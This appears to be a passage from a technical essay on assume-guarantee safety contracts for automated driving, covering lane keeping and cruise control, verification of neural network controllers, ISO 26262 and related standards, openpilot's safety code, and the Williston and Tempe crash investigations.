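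Finally, the guarantees must be safety properties, which means that any violation happens at a definite step. Suppose lane keeping guarantees that it will eventually return to the centre if cruise control eventually slows down, and cruise control guarantees that it will eventually slow down if lane keeping eventually returns to the centre. Both could delay forever without either failing at any particular step. A deadline removes the problem, because any violation of a guarantee to slow down within ten seconds happens at a definite step.

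Promises without deadlines can also cause problems without a circular dependency. The emergency-braking example that Narter and colleagues adapted had assumed that the urgent and warning signals would each be off again and again. The two signals could still take turns being on forever, so the car would never move. Narter and colleagues instead assumed that both signals would be off at the same time again and again.

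### A bend that tightens too quickly

Nenchev and colleagues argue that their two contracts contain no feedback loop that could make the reasoning circular. This is right for the ranges in the table of contracts, because lane keeping's software clips its command to at most 0.15 per metre at any speed. Cruise control can therefore rely on that range even if lane keeping is failing, and lane keeping can then rely on the speed range.

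The speed limit in bends is harder to fit into this argument. The lane-keeping model assumes that the car follows the commanded curvature. A real car does so only while its tyres grip, which depends on cruise control keeping the speed within the limit. That limit depends in turn on the curvature that lane keeping commands.

Suppose the car is doing 130 km/h when lane keeping follows an exit ramp with a radius of 50 m. The limit drops at once to 71 km/h, but cruise control, braking at 4 m/s², needs 4.1 seconds and 114 m to slow to that speed. As described in the paper, the check uses the same curvature before and after each step, so it would miss this problem. Nenchev and colleagues point out that most automated cars can see further ahead, and they explain how to add that preview to the model, but their experiments did not include it.

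A contract with the right timing could close the gap. Lane keeping would announce its curvature one step ahead and tighten the path no faster than cruise control can slow down. At 20 m/s, cruise control can lose 0.8 m/s in one step of 0.2 seconds. Because the permitted curvature depends on the square of the speed, lane keeping could then raise it by about 8.5 per cent, since (20/19.2)² is 1.085. Cruise control would promise to be slow enough when the new curvature takes effect. The remaining condition falls on the road, which must not tighten by more than that within the 4 m or so that the car covers in a step. (No supplier can guarantee this, but a map or a camera could check it in advance.)

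Braking in a bend also uses some of the tyres' grip, but the speed-limit formula assigns all of it to steering, and neither contract specifies how the two functions should share it. The tyres can provide a total acceleration of about 7.85 m/s², and the braking and sideways parts combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. Keeping 4 m/s² of braking available for the lead car therefore limits sideways acceleration to 6.75 m/s², which lowers the speed limit for the 50-metre bend from 19.8 to 18.4 m/s.

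In an earlier study, *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016) modelled more of this interaction. Their steering equations included the car's speed, and their speed equation included its sideways motion and turning. They used a contract to limit each function's effect on the other, and constructed controllers to satisfy it instead of checking finished ones.

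Xu and colleagues describe the safe states with a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The controller must keep the rate of change of h at or above −γh, where γ is a positive constant. The closer the car gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach, and it may not cross the edge. An optimiser makes the smallest change to an existing controller's command that satisfies this condition. The existing controller can be a black box, so it could in principle be a neural network. Xu and colleagues demonstrated the method in a commercial vehicle simulator.

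### Networks that take turns

Circularity is easier to avoid when controllers work one after another. In *Compositional and contract-based verification for autonomous driving on road networks* (2017), Liebenwein, Schwarting and colleagues verified models of individual stretches of road and used contracts to combine them, covering parts of Manhattan. They could reuse a stretch wherever the same geometry occurred, and add a new one without verifying the others again. Any controller that satisfied the contracts counted as safe.

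Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, applied the idea to neural networks that steer a model racing car in simulation. Their tracks consist of straights and of left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each kind of segment has a region where the car must enter and a region where it must leave. The proof has to show that:

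- from anywhere in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall;
- every exit region lies within the entry region of any segment that may come next.

This applies Hoare's preconditions and postconditions to stretches of track instead of programs. The proof is by induction over segments rather than time steps, and it shows that on any track built from these pieces, the car never crashes and completes every segment.

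Ivanov and colleagues trained only two steering networks, one for each angle of right turn. They mirrored these networks for left turns and also used the 90-degree network on straights. The car ran at constant throttle with a top speed of 2.4 m/s and sensed its surroundings with 21 simulated laser rays. For comparison, they also trained single networks on a whole track, with up to 256 neurons per layer, but none completed a lap safely.

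Each network had to leave the car in a small region where the next could start. An algorithm derived these regions from test drives, and the entry region it found was only 8 cm wide on a 1.5 m track and allowed a heading error of at most about a quarter of a degree. To meet this requirement, Ivanov and colleagues rewarded the networks for staying near the middle after most turns. They repeated the training three or four times with different rewards before verification succeeded.

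For verification, each of the four turns was divided into 1,000 cases, which took between 6 and 12 hours each on average. On the 80-core machine used, that amounts to about 19 days if every core stays busy. Much of this time was needed because the controller runs only ten times a second. The car travels 24 cm between runs, and the entry region had to be longer to allow for this. Without the extra length, 20 cases per turn were enough, and each took two or three hours.

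The division between networks is also incomplete. Another set of small networks identifies the segment from the laser readings, and far from a sharp turn it can mistake the turn for a straight. Ivanov and colleagues do not assume that the segment is identified correctly, so their proof for each segment covers the whole controller, including any steering network selected by mistake. A developer who retrained the network for 120-degree turns would therefore have to repeat the proof for any other segment in which the car might use it.

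Nenchev and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for dividing up a controller, but their two functions run at the same time, so control of the car never passes from one to the other.

### When the functions come from different suppliers

Suppose one supplier provides lane keeping and another provides cruise control, and the car runs off a bend. If the promises have no times attached, each supplier can truthfully say that its assumption was false. With times attached, there is a first step at which something went wrong. A supplier whose guarantee failed at that step can't blame the other, because its own assumption had held until then. If both guarantees failed at that step, both suppliers are in breach. If one of the conditions was already false when the functions were switched on, the integrator is responsible, because its software allowed them to start. An investigator needs a record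 of both functions with synchronised clocks to tell these cases apart.

Neither supplier can prove that the contracts fit together. The lane-keeping supplier may never see the cruise controller's contract, and it doesn't know how long its announced curvature takes to reach the cruise controller. Only the integrator has both contracts and knows the timing of the signals between the controllers, so the integrator has to do the proof by induction. The proof has to cover each combination that the driver can select. When only cruise control is on, the driver is steering, and no supplier has guaranteed a limit on how quickly the driver will tighten a bend. For this reason, Xu and colleagues designed their controllers to work both separately and together.

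Software can do some of the integrator's calculations. Narter and colleagues extended Pacti to also calculate a missing component's contract for behaviour over time. In their emergency-braking example, the whole system should keep the car's speed in the next step to at most d − 1 m/s, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and the step lasts one second. The vehicle follows its speed command to within 0.5 m/s. The supervisor, treated as the missing component, must therefore never command more than d − 1.5 m/s, which is 3.5 m/s when the obstacle is 5 m away. The program derived this and the other requirements automatically, and showed that the existing supervisor already met them. An integrator could use the same calculation to turn one supplier's contract into a specification for the other.

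However, the example is a chain of components, so it doesn't test the program on components that depend on each other. The running time can also rise steeply with the number of internal signals that the calculation must eliminate. In one family of tests, it took 0.06 seconds for two signals and 27 seconds for six, and ran for more than ten minutes with eight. The calculated requirements are always sufficient but can be stricter than necessary. In random tests on small problems, only 35 per cent of the non-trivial requirements were exact, so an integrator that relied on them might reject a controller that would have been safe in its car.

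## Automotive standards for parts developed without a known vehicle

Vehicle makers and their suppliers already divide safety work, and they mostly describe the division in prose instead of formulas. The main rules are in ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which covers electrical and electronic systems, including software, in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. The 2018 edition replaced the first one, from 2011.

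Safety work normally starts with the vehicle. The integrator lists the hazards that a failure could cause and rates them by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D requires the greatest risk reduction. From these it derives requirements for each part. A supplier that wants to sell one part to several vehicle makers can't work in this order, because it doesn't know the vehicle.

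ISO 26262 lets a supplier that doesn't know the target vehicle develop a "safety element out of context", a part built to requirements the supplier has assumed. Typical examples are microcontrollers and communication software, according to the 2020 *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association. A neural network sold to several vehicle makers could be another.

### Assume first, confirm later

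For the network that brakes at 43 m, the procedure would look like this:

1. The supplier assumes a safety requirement, here that the network commands full braking once the measured gap falls to 43 m, and assigns it an ASIL.
2. The supplier assumes a design for the rest of the vehicle: a gap error of at most 1 m, a delay of at most 0.1 s and brakes that deliver at least 5 m/s².
3. The supplier develops and checks the network with the rigour that the ASIL demands.
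4. The supplier writes a safety manual, which lists the assumed requirements and the conditions that the integrator has to meet. These conditions are the assumptions of use.
5. The integrator derives requirements from its own vehicle's hazards and compares them with the assumed ones.
6. The integrator confirms that the assumptions of use hold in its vehicle.

The comparison of requirements checks whether the guarantee is strong enough for this vehicle, and the final step establishes that the vehicle satisfies the assumption. ZVEI states that the part fulfils its assumed requirements only if the vehicle satisfies all the applicable assumptions of use, much as a formal contract would. ZVEI also warns in the guideline that integrators can easily overlook how much work the manual leaves to them.

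Parts often have settings that can change their assumptions. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), which concerns chip design, says the supplier should verify such a part in every possible configuration or justify not doing so. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (2015), Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues set out a process for developing and integrating such parts with two kinds of contract from their earlier work. A strong contract must hold in every vehicle the part is intended for, and a weak contract applies only in some. The braking network could have a strong contract about the format of its input and two weak ones about brakes, one with a threshold of 43 m for 5 m/s² and the other with a threshold of 53 m for 4 m/s². An integrator would then look up the threshold for its brakes in the manual.

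Šljivo and colleagues thought such a process was needed because the first edition of ISO 26262 specified what information an integrator needs but gave no guidance on systematically capturing and validating the assumptions. They tried the process on software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines.

### When an assumption proves false at integration

If the integrator's brake tests show a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the network is unsuitable for the vehicle under ZVEI's guideline unless the integrator adds safety measures. Any departure from the manual's instructions needs a justification.

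ISO 26262 also calls for an impact analysis when the assumptions don't fit the new context, to identify which safety work to repeat. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) notes this in a study of whether an existing program for separating software on a shared chip could qualify as a safety element out of context. Applied FuSa (2025), a podcast for safety engineers, adds that a change in the surroundings requires an impact analysis even if the product stays the same.

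In the braking example, the integrator has several ways out:

- It can fit better brakes, which leaves the supplier's evidence intact.
- It can ask for a network that brakes at 53 m, in which case the supplier has to verify the new threshold.
- It can keep the network and allow it to operate only up to 17.9 m/s (64 km/h). At that speed the car needs 40.1 m to stop at 4 m/s². The sensor error and the delay add 2.8 m, so 43 m is just enough.

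The speed limit is an additional safety measure in ZVEI's sense. It also creates a new requirement that the software enforcing the limit works and the speedometer is accurate.

This works only if the supplier thought of the brakes. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that safety standards rely on an implicit argument that following their requirements yields a complete set of assumptions. It recommends an assurance case that makes this argument explicit, so that an auditor can check whether the supplier considered how the vehicle maker would integrate the part, and whether the vehicle maker considered how people would use the vehicle.

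### The development interface agreement

When a supplier builds a part to order, the two firms make a development interface agreement. ISO 26262 makes the customer and the supplier jointly responsible for complying with its rules on shared development, and the agreement describes their roles. Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, a paper with a lead author from Ford, list what the firms have to settle:

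- who is responsible for each document;
- whether the supplier hands a document over or only shows it on its premises;
- when the exchange takes place, and whether it covers the full document or a short version;
- whether the customer approves the document, reviews it in full or only spot-checks it.

According to a training slide from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, each side also names a safety manager, and the agreement records the target ASILs.

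Such an agreement divides work between the companies, whereas a formal contract divides behaviour between components. The agreement could state that the supplier delivers a timing report in March and that the integrator will spot-check it, without stating how many milliseconds the network may take. That limit belongs in the technical requirements. Frese and colleagues note that ISO 26262 offers no set method for splitting technical responsibility, because the standard has to suit many kinds of project. Applied FuSa reports that the agreement is surprisingly often just a table of the documents that the standard demands.

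Off-the-shelf parts developed out of context are exempt from these rules, so their supplier and the integrator may have no such agreement. The integrator still has to validate the assumptions in its own vehicle, but it may have only the safety manual to rely on. This arrangement is weak for a neural network because the integrator would often need to ask what the training data contained.

### Hazards without a fault

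ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by system malfunctions and explicitly excludes how well a system performs when it works as designed. A neural network can miss a pedestrian even when its code has no bugs and its chip has no defects.

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO first issued it as a preliminary specification and made it a full standard in 2022. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* explains that ISO developed it because ISO 26262 did not sufficiently address performance limits and a system's poor awareness of its situation. Developers have to look for triggering conditions that expose a weakness in the system, such as a low sun, and consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

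ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the document written specifically for learned components. It covers dangers from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI. The ISO draft's table of contents lists separate chapters on data and on the choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures, as well as guidance on deriving safety requirements. The document also covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle, such as a system that monitors cars in the field, but not the development of that outside system.

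ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties from which a developer can build a safety argument. It focuses on machine learning in general rather than the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it does not settle whether a developer should use a verifier like NCubeV. It is also likely to change, because a publicly available specification (PAS) is a preliminary document and ISO marked this one for revision on 10 February 2026.

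UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and lets the developer choose the technical methods. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure during operation whether the claims in the safety case still hold. An integrator could use one to track how often an assumption fails.

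The documents complement one another, as the taxiing network illustrates. It was far less accurate on dark images than on bright ones. If a similar network steered a car, this weakness would not count as a malfunction under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, darkness would be a triggering condition, and the integrator might exclude night driving from the operational design domain. ISO/PAS 8800 would point to the missing dark images in the training data. With an indicator of the kind UL 4600 requires, the integrator could measure how often customers still used the system in the dark.

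Some of the older rules are hard to apply to a neural network. A part made for many vehicles usually contains functions that a given vehicle doesn't need, and ISO 26262 accepts this if the integrator makes sure those functions are inactive. ZVEI suggests letting the compiler remove unused code and measuring which functions run. If a network recognises both obstacles and traffic lights, however, both functions may use the same weights. In that case, the integrator can ignore the traffic-light output, but removing the weights that produce it would also change how the network detects obstacles.

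### What assumptions of use look like

Assumptions of use are usually written as ordinary sentences, whereas the assumptions in a formal contract are sets of runs. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) counts timing constraints and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle as assumptions of use, and lists electrical characteristics and communication protocols separately as assumptions about the environment. Many of these are easy to turn into formulas.

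Other assumptions concern people or procedures. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software platform for cars, publishes the assumptions of use for a library that reads and writes data files. One is that the integrator will keep copies of all source files and build tools, for example on a server without internet access. This matters for safety because an integrator that can't rebuild the software can't repair it, but no signal inside the car can be used to check that the copies exist. Another is that the integrator will turn the remaining assumptions into statements with references or automatic checks "whenever possible", which in effect leaves part of the formalisation to the integrator.

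Šljivo and colleagues concluded that formal contracts could capture all safety-relevant information in theory, but that this is unreasonable in practice, so their contracts contain both formal and informal assumptions. Suppliers can at least make the informal assumptions easy to find. In *Assumptions of Use*, part of the documentation for one of its products, Microchip numbers each condition that the integrator must verify and fulfil, which separates these conditions from recommendations.

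None of this helps if the integrator doesn't read the manual. In exida's *SEooC is no longer about safety, it's about liability and blamethrowing*, the consultant Jonathan Moore claims that this is now normal. He writes that even a basic car comes with more safety documentation than its engineers have time to read, and that suppliers write so much because they fear liability. Moore offers long experience in the industry but no figures on how many assumptions go unchecked, and his claim that such workflows cause most safety-related accidents is unsupported. His account of the incentives is plausible all the same, since a supplier gains from every condition it adds. (Whether such conditions protect the supplier in court is a separate question, treated below.)

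### Writing three assumptions as tests

A runtime monitor can check some assumptions in place of a human reader, provided that they can be written as tests on signals available in the car. Passing a test counts as evidence only if it implies that the assumption holds. The figures below are illustrative.

Execution time is the easiest. Suppose the manual requires the processor to deliver a command within 20 ms of each camera image. The monitor records both times and checks

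t_command − t_image ≤ 20 ms.

This test alone would never raise an alarm if the network froze and sent nothing. With 20 images a second, two successive commands should never be more than 70 ms apart, so the monitor also needs to raise an alarm when no command arrives for longer than that. The monitor should run on separate hardware with its own clock, since a monitor on the network's processor might freeze too.

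The integrator must still work out how the 20 ms contribute to the vehicle's total delay. The braking contract allows 100 ms between the measured gap crossing the threshold and the brakes taking hold. The gap may cross the threshold just after the camera has taken an image, so 50 ms can pass before the next one. Computing takes another 20 ms, which leaves 30 ms for the brakes, very little for real ones. Other software on the same processor can also invalidate the supplier's timing tests. Moore, for example, complains of mandatory self-test programs that take up 75 per cent of a processor.

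Camera calibration is harder. A program can calculate the distance to an obstacle from the angle at which a camera sees the obstacle's lower edge. For a camera 1.4 m above a flat road, this angle is 1.909 degrees below the horizontal at 42 m and 1.865 degrees at 43 m. If the camera tilts down by 0.04 degrees and the program does not correct for it, the calculated distance is about 1 m too long, which is the contract's entire tolerance. Even light braking probably tips a car's nose down by more than 0.04 degrees.

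No monitor can easily measure the tilt that precisely while the car moves. It can compare the camera with a laser sensor instead and check

|d_camera − d_laser| ≤ 0.9 m.

If the laser is accurate to within 0.1 m, passing this test implies that the camera's distance is within 1 m of the truth. But both sensors have to measure the same obstacle at the same moment. At 20 m/s, two perfect readings taken 50 ms apart differ by 1 m, and the test would fail. The monitor also has nothing to compare when the road ahead is empty. Finally, the test replaces an assumption about the camera with one about the laser, which fails in rain and snow.

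The third assumption is that the driver is paying attention. The contract needs the driver to be able to correct the car's mistakes in time. A monitor could check that a cabin camera has seen the driver's eyes on the road within the last two seconds, but people can look at the road while thinking about something else. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page from its owner's manual, warns that the car's monitoring system may fail to issue an alert when the driver is inattentive, and that drivers shouldn't rely on it to validate their behaviour.

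*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* makes a stronger objection about Level 2 cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. It argues that people who supervise a system that seldom errs can't be expected to react instantly when it does, and that a safe drive can turn fatal within seconds. If so, the assumption may be false for many drivers who pass every test of where they are looking.

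| Assumption | Test while driving | What remains to be assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Each command follows its image within 20 ms | Compare the two times, and raise an alarm after 70 ms without a command | The clock is right and the monitor is running |
| The camera's distance is accurate to 1 m | Compare it with the laser | The laser is accurate to 0.1 m, and both see the same obstacle at the same moment |
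| The driver can correct a mistake in time | Eyes on the road within the last 2 s | The driver understands what is happening and reacts quickly enough |

### openpilot: a learned model behind fixed limits

openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system from the company comma.ai, relies on this last assumption. It replaces the lane keeping and adaptive cruise control that a car came with, and a learned model does the driving. The model's commands pass through a small circuit board called the panda, which connects comma.ai's device to the CAN bus, the network that links the car's own computers. Safety code on the panda blocks any command outside fixed limits. It is a kind of shield, although a much simpler one than the highway controller's, because it doesn't calculate whether the car can still stop behind the one in front.

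comma.ai's *Safety* document sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control at once by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For the second requirement the project observes ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. It translates the sideways limit into one figure: at maximum actuation, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move 1 m to the side. The document refers readers to the code for the limits on individual cars.

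If the sideways acceleration were constant, it would be about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide has 85 cm of room on each side, so a wrong command at the limit would take it over the line after about 0.83 seconds. If the driver needed 1.5 seconds to respond, the car would by then be 2.8 m off course, in the next lane or off the road. The limit therefore protects only a driver who is ready to hold the wheel against the wrong command without having to look up first.

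An older comma.ai post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, explains how the driver retakes control. The panda keeps a variable called "controls_allowed" and blocks all control messages while it is false. Switching on cruise control sets the variable to true, and cancelling cruise control or touching the brake sets it to false. In the standard version described there, pressing the accelerator also cancelled control, but a setting could turn this off.

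The post concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, so users may change the model as they like. In the narrow sense of ISO 26262, this is a reasonable claim about the limits, since the panda enforces them whatever the model commands. The claim rests on the principle that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". That principle does not hold for the 43-metre contract, where the car hits the obstacle if the network does nothing. openpilot's safety code guards against commands that are too strong and leaves everything the model fails to do to the driver. According to comma.ai's *Limitations* page, for example, the system may not steer to avoid stopped vehicles, construction barriers, pedestrians or animals.

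The post's claim that functional safety depends on nothing running on the main device is also hard to reconcile with its first principle, that the driver must always pay attention. The driver monitoring software evidently runs on that device, since it is a Python file and the panda's safety code is written in C. The post also tells users to leave the driver monitoring alone.

### How comma.ai tests the safety code

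The safety code belongs to a library called opendbc. The project's description of *opendbc* lists these automatic checks:

- a program searches the code for common errors and for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for writing safer C;
- strict compiler settings turn warnings into errors;
- unit tests check the safety logic for each supported variant of a car;
- those tests must run every line of the safety code;
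- a mutation test checks the MISRA checks themselves, which generally means planting violations on purpose to see whether the checker finds them.

comma.ai says that it also tests the software in simulation, on the actual electronics and in vehicles before each release. When the panda powers up, it starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until the software selects a mode for the car. Release versions disable the mode that permits all output, although users can compile a version that includes it.

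This is a thorough programme for a small piece of code, and anyone can inspect it. But running every line shows only that each line ran in at least one test. If the permitted steering force is too high for a particular car, code that enforces it correctly can still pass. The 0.9-second limit describes how the car moves, so only measurements on that car can confirm it.

### Modified copies

Since the code is open, anyone can publish a modified copy, known as a fork. *Safety* forbids forks from disabling or weakening the driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation. A fork that changes the safety code can't use the openpilot trademark, and it must keep and pass all the safety tests and add tests for whatever it changed. comma.ai bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

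The rules put no such conditions on a new driving model. This follows the logic of a shield, but a shield doesn't limit how often the driver has to step in. A fork with a worse model could comply with every rule and still depend far more on the driver's attention.

### The carmaker is not a party

In an ordinary car, the vehicle maker is the integrator and confirms the assumptions. For openpilot, several parties share that job. Owners fit the device and its cable harness to the car, volunteers write most of the software that adapts openpilot to each model, and comma.ai does the final safety and quality validation. *Safety* states that openpilot comes with no warranty of fitness for any purpose.

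The carmaker takes no part in the openpilot project, although openpilot depends on its work. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that the project gets "a lot of protection" from the car's built-in safety model by using only messages designed for driver assistance. This is an assumption about the carmaker's software, and the carmaker has provided no safety manual to support it. Volunteers work out what the messages mean by recording drives in which they switch the assistance systems on and turn the wheel to both extremes. The recordings show only the behaviour that occurred during those drives. In the highway study, by contrast, Prebet and colleagues could examine the simulator, so they discovered that "brake" could speed a car up.

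The carmaker's engineers also presumably assessed the steering assuming that commands would come from the factory's lane-keeping computer, but openpilot now sends them instead. Under ISO 26262, this change would call for an impact analysis, but the carmaker doesn't know about the change and comma.ai doesn't have the carmaker's analysis of the steering.

The carmaker also has no obligation to tell comma.ai when it changes the car's software. openpilot identifies car models by looking up the software versions of their computers in a database, so it may recognise that a version is new. But the version number doesn't show whether the steering now responds differently to the same message, and the safety code's unit tests would still pass even if it did.

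## Two crashes in cars that combined suppliers' systems: Williston 2016 and Tempe 2018

In two fatal crashes, the car depended on a person to correct its mistakes, and that person was not watching the road. A Tesla hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016, and an Uber test vehicle built on a Volvo killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated both crashes. It looks for causes and makes recommendations but doesn't assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

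As far as is publicly known, neither Tesla nor Uber had a formal contract of the kind described above. The assumptions and guarantees below are therefore a retrospective analysis based on the investigations and the companies' statements.

### Williston: a truck across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown (WUFT, 2016) was driving a Tesla Model S on US Highway 27A with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, and the driver had to supervise it. An oncoming truck turned left across his lanes. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car struck the trailer at 74 mph (33 m/s) in a 65 mph zone and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof. Neither Brown nor the car had braked.

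The weather was clear, the road was dry, and an approaching driver could see the junction from 345 m away. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calculated that the trailer should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. At 33 m/s the car covers about 232 m in that time, and it needs about 109 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s², so a driver who was watching would have had more than three seconds to react.

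### What Tesla and Mobileye said

Mobileye supplied the vision system that interpreted the car's camera images. After the crash, it said that emergency braking systems of that generation were meant to prevent rear-end collisions and did not respond to vehicles crossing from the side. It planned to add that ability in 2018.

Tesla instead said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. It later added that the trailer's radar signature resembled that of an overhead road sign, and that the software ignored such signatures to avoid braking unnecessarily.

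In contract terms, Mobileye placed the crossing truck outside the system's assumption, while Tesla described a system that might have braked in less unusual conditions. The NTSB report doesn't mention Mobileye, but its conclusion is closer to Mobileye's account. The NTSB found that the car's system was "not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was meant for crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, neither a Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing traffic.

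Tesla's account has some support too. The NTSB describes a feature that could brake for an object the camera had not recognised as a vehicle, if the radar also detected it. The car's records contain no sign that it detected the truck, and the images recovered from its camera do not show the crash. Only Tesla had the software to read the rest of the data, so the investigators depended on one party to the dispute for that evidence.

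The two companies ended their partnership that summer. In September 2016 Mobileye said it had warned Tesla in 2015 not to let drivers use Autopilot with their hands off the wheel. It said Tesla had assured Mobileye that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla disputed Mobileye's account of the split and said Mobileye had withdrawn because Tesla was developing its own vision system.

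### What Tesla let drivers do

Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, with full attention and both hands on the wheel. Vehicles join and leave a limited-access road by ramps and none cross it, so restricting Autopilot to such roads would have satisfied the assumption that no vehicle crosses the car's path. US-27A has junctions and private driveways, so vehicles can cross it.

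The software did not enforce this condition, although it had the information to do so. It determined the type of road from satellite positioning, commercial map data and the speed signs its camera recognised. It classified US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have allowed a cruising speed of 90 mph there. Earlier in the trip, Brown had used Autopilot on a two-lane road without a central divider. The software classified that road as "non-preferred", but responded only by limiting the car to 5 mph above the speed limit.

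Board member Christopher Hart pointed out in a separate statement that US-27A is arguably a highway, so even a driver who had read the manual might have thought Autopilot was allowed there. He added that very few owners read the manual. An assumption of use at least goes to an engineer whose job is to check it, but Tesla addressed this one to its customers.

Tesla monitored the assumption that the driver was attentive by measuring the torque that hands applied to the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. It showed seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes, and each time Brown responded enough to keep Autopilot running.

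The NTSB considers steering force a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The warnings were also far too slow. Above 45 mph, the first came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel. Brown last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he set the speed to 74 mph, and the car then travelled about 3.7 km. A United Nations regulation that was about to take effect required a warning after 15 seconds, which is still twice as long as the trailer was visible.

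The table sets out the implied contracts. All four assumptions were false on the day.

| Guarantee | Assumption it relied on | Who could have known it might be false | Who could have checked it while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for a vehicle ahead in its lane | No vehicle crosses the car's path | Mobileye and Tesla | Tesla's software, indirectly, from the type of road |
| Autopilot keeps the car in its lane at a safe speed and distance | The road has ramps and no junctions | Tesla, which had not blocked other roads | Tesla's software, from map data |
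| The car and its driver together avoid whatever Autopilot misses | The driver is watching and will brake | Tesla, from its records of hands on the wheel | Tesla's software, preferably with a camera facing the driver |
| A car going straight on can pass the junction | Turning vehicles give way | Everyone | The driver |

In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time before the first warning and disabled the steering function for a while after three warnings. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and one person died (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020). By then Tesla had replaced Mobileye's vision system with its own.

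### Who answered for the Williston crash

The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to give way, a noncriminal traffic violation. A blood test showed that he had used marijuana, but the investigators couldn't determine whether it had impaired him.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation that covered 43,781 Teslas and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. Later that year, Brown's family said through its lawyers that the car was not to blame.

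The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention as probable causes, and attributed the inattention to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways the manual warned against. These findings are compatible with NHTSA's, because NHTSA asked whether the system worked as designed, while the NTSB also criticised the design.

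### Tempe: a pedestrian with a changing label

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a 2017 Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and driving software, which could follow routes that Uber had mapped in advance. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) with an operator behind the wheel when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), pushed her bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

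The sensors detected her early enough. The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows what the software made of the measurements:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
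| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes |
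| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

Whenever the classification changed, the software treated the object as new and discarded its earlier positions, which were evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have had to infer from her movement that she might cross, because it had no built-in expectation that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk.

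In effect, the part of the software that predicted paths assumed that an object would keep its label, but the part that assigned labels did not guarantee this. Uber had designed how the two worked together, so no supplier had withheld anything. The software could also have monitored the assumption by counting label changes. A rule that slowed the car after two changes would have acted 4.2 seconds and about 80 m before impact. However, such a rule might often have slowed the car needlessly, and Uber was already worried about false alarms.

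### One second without braking

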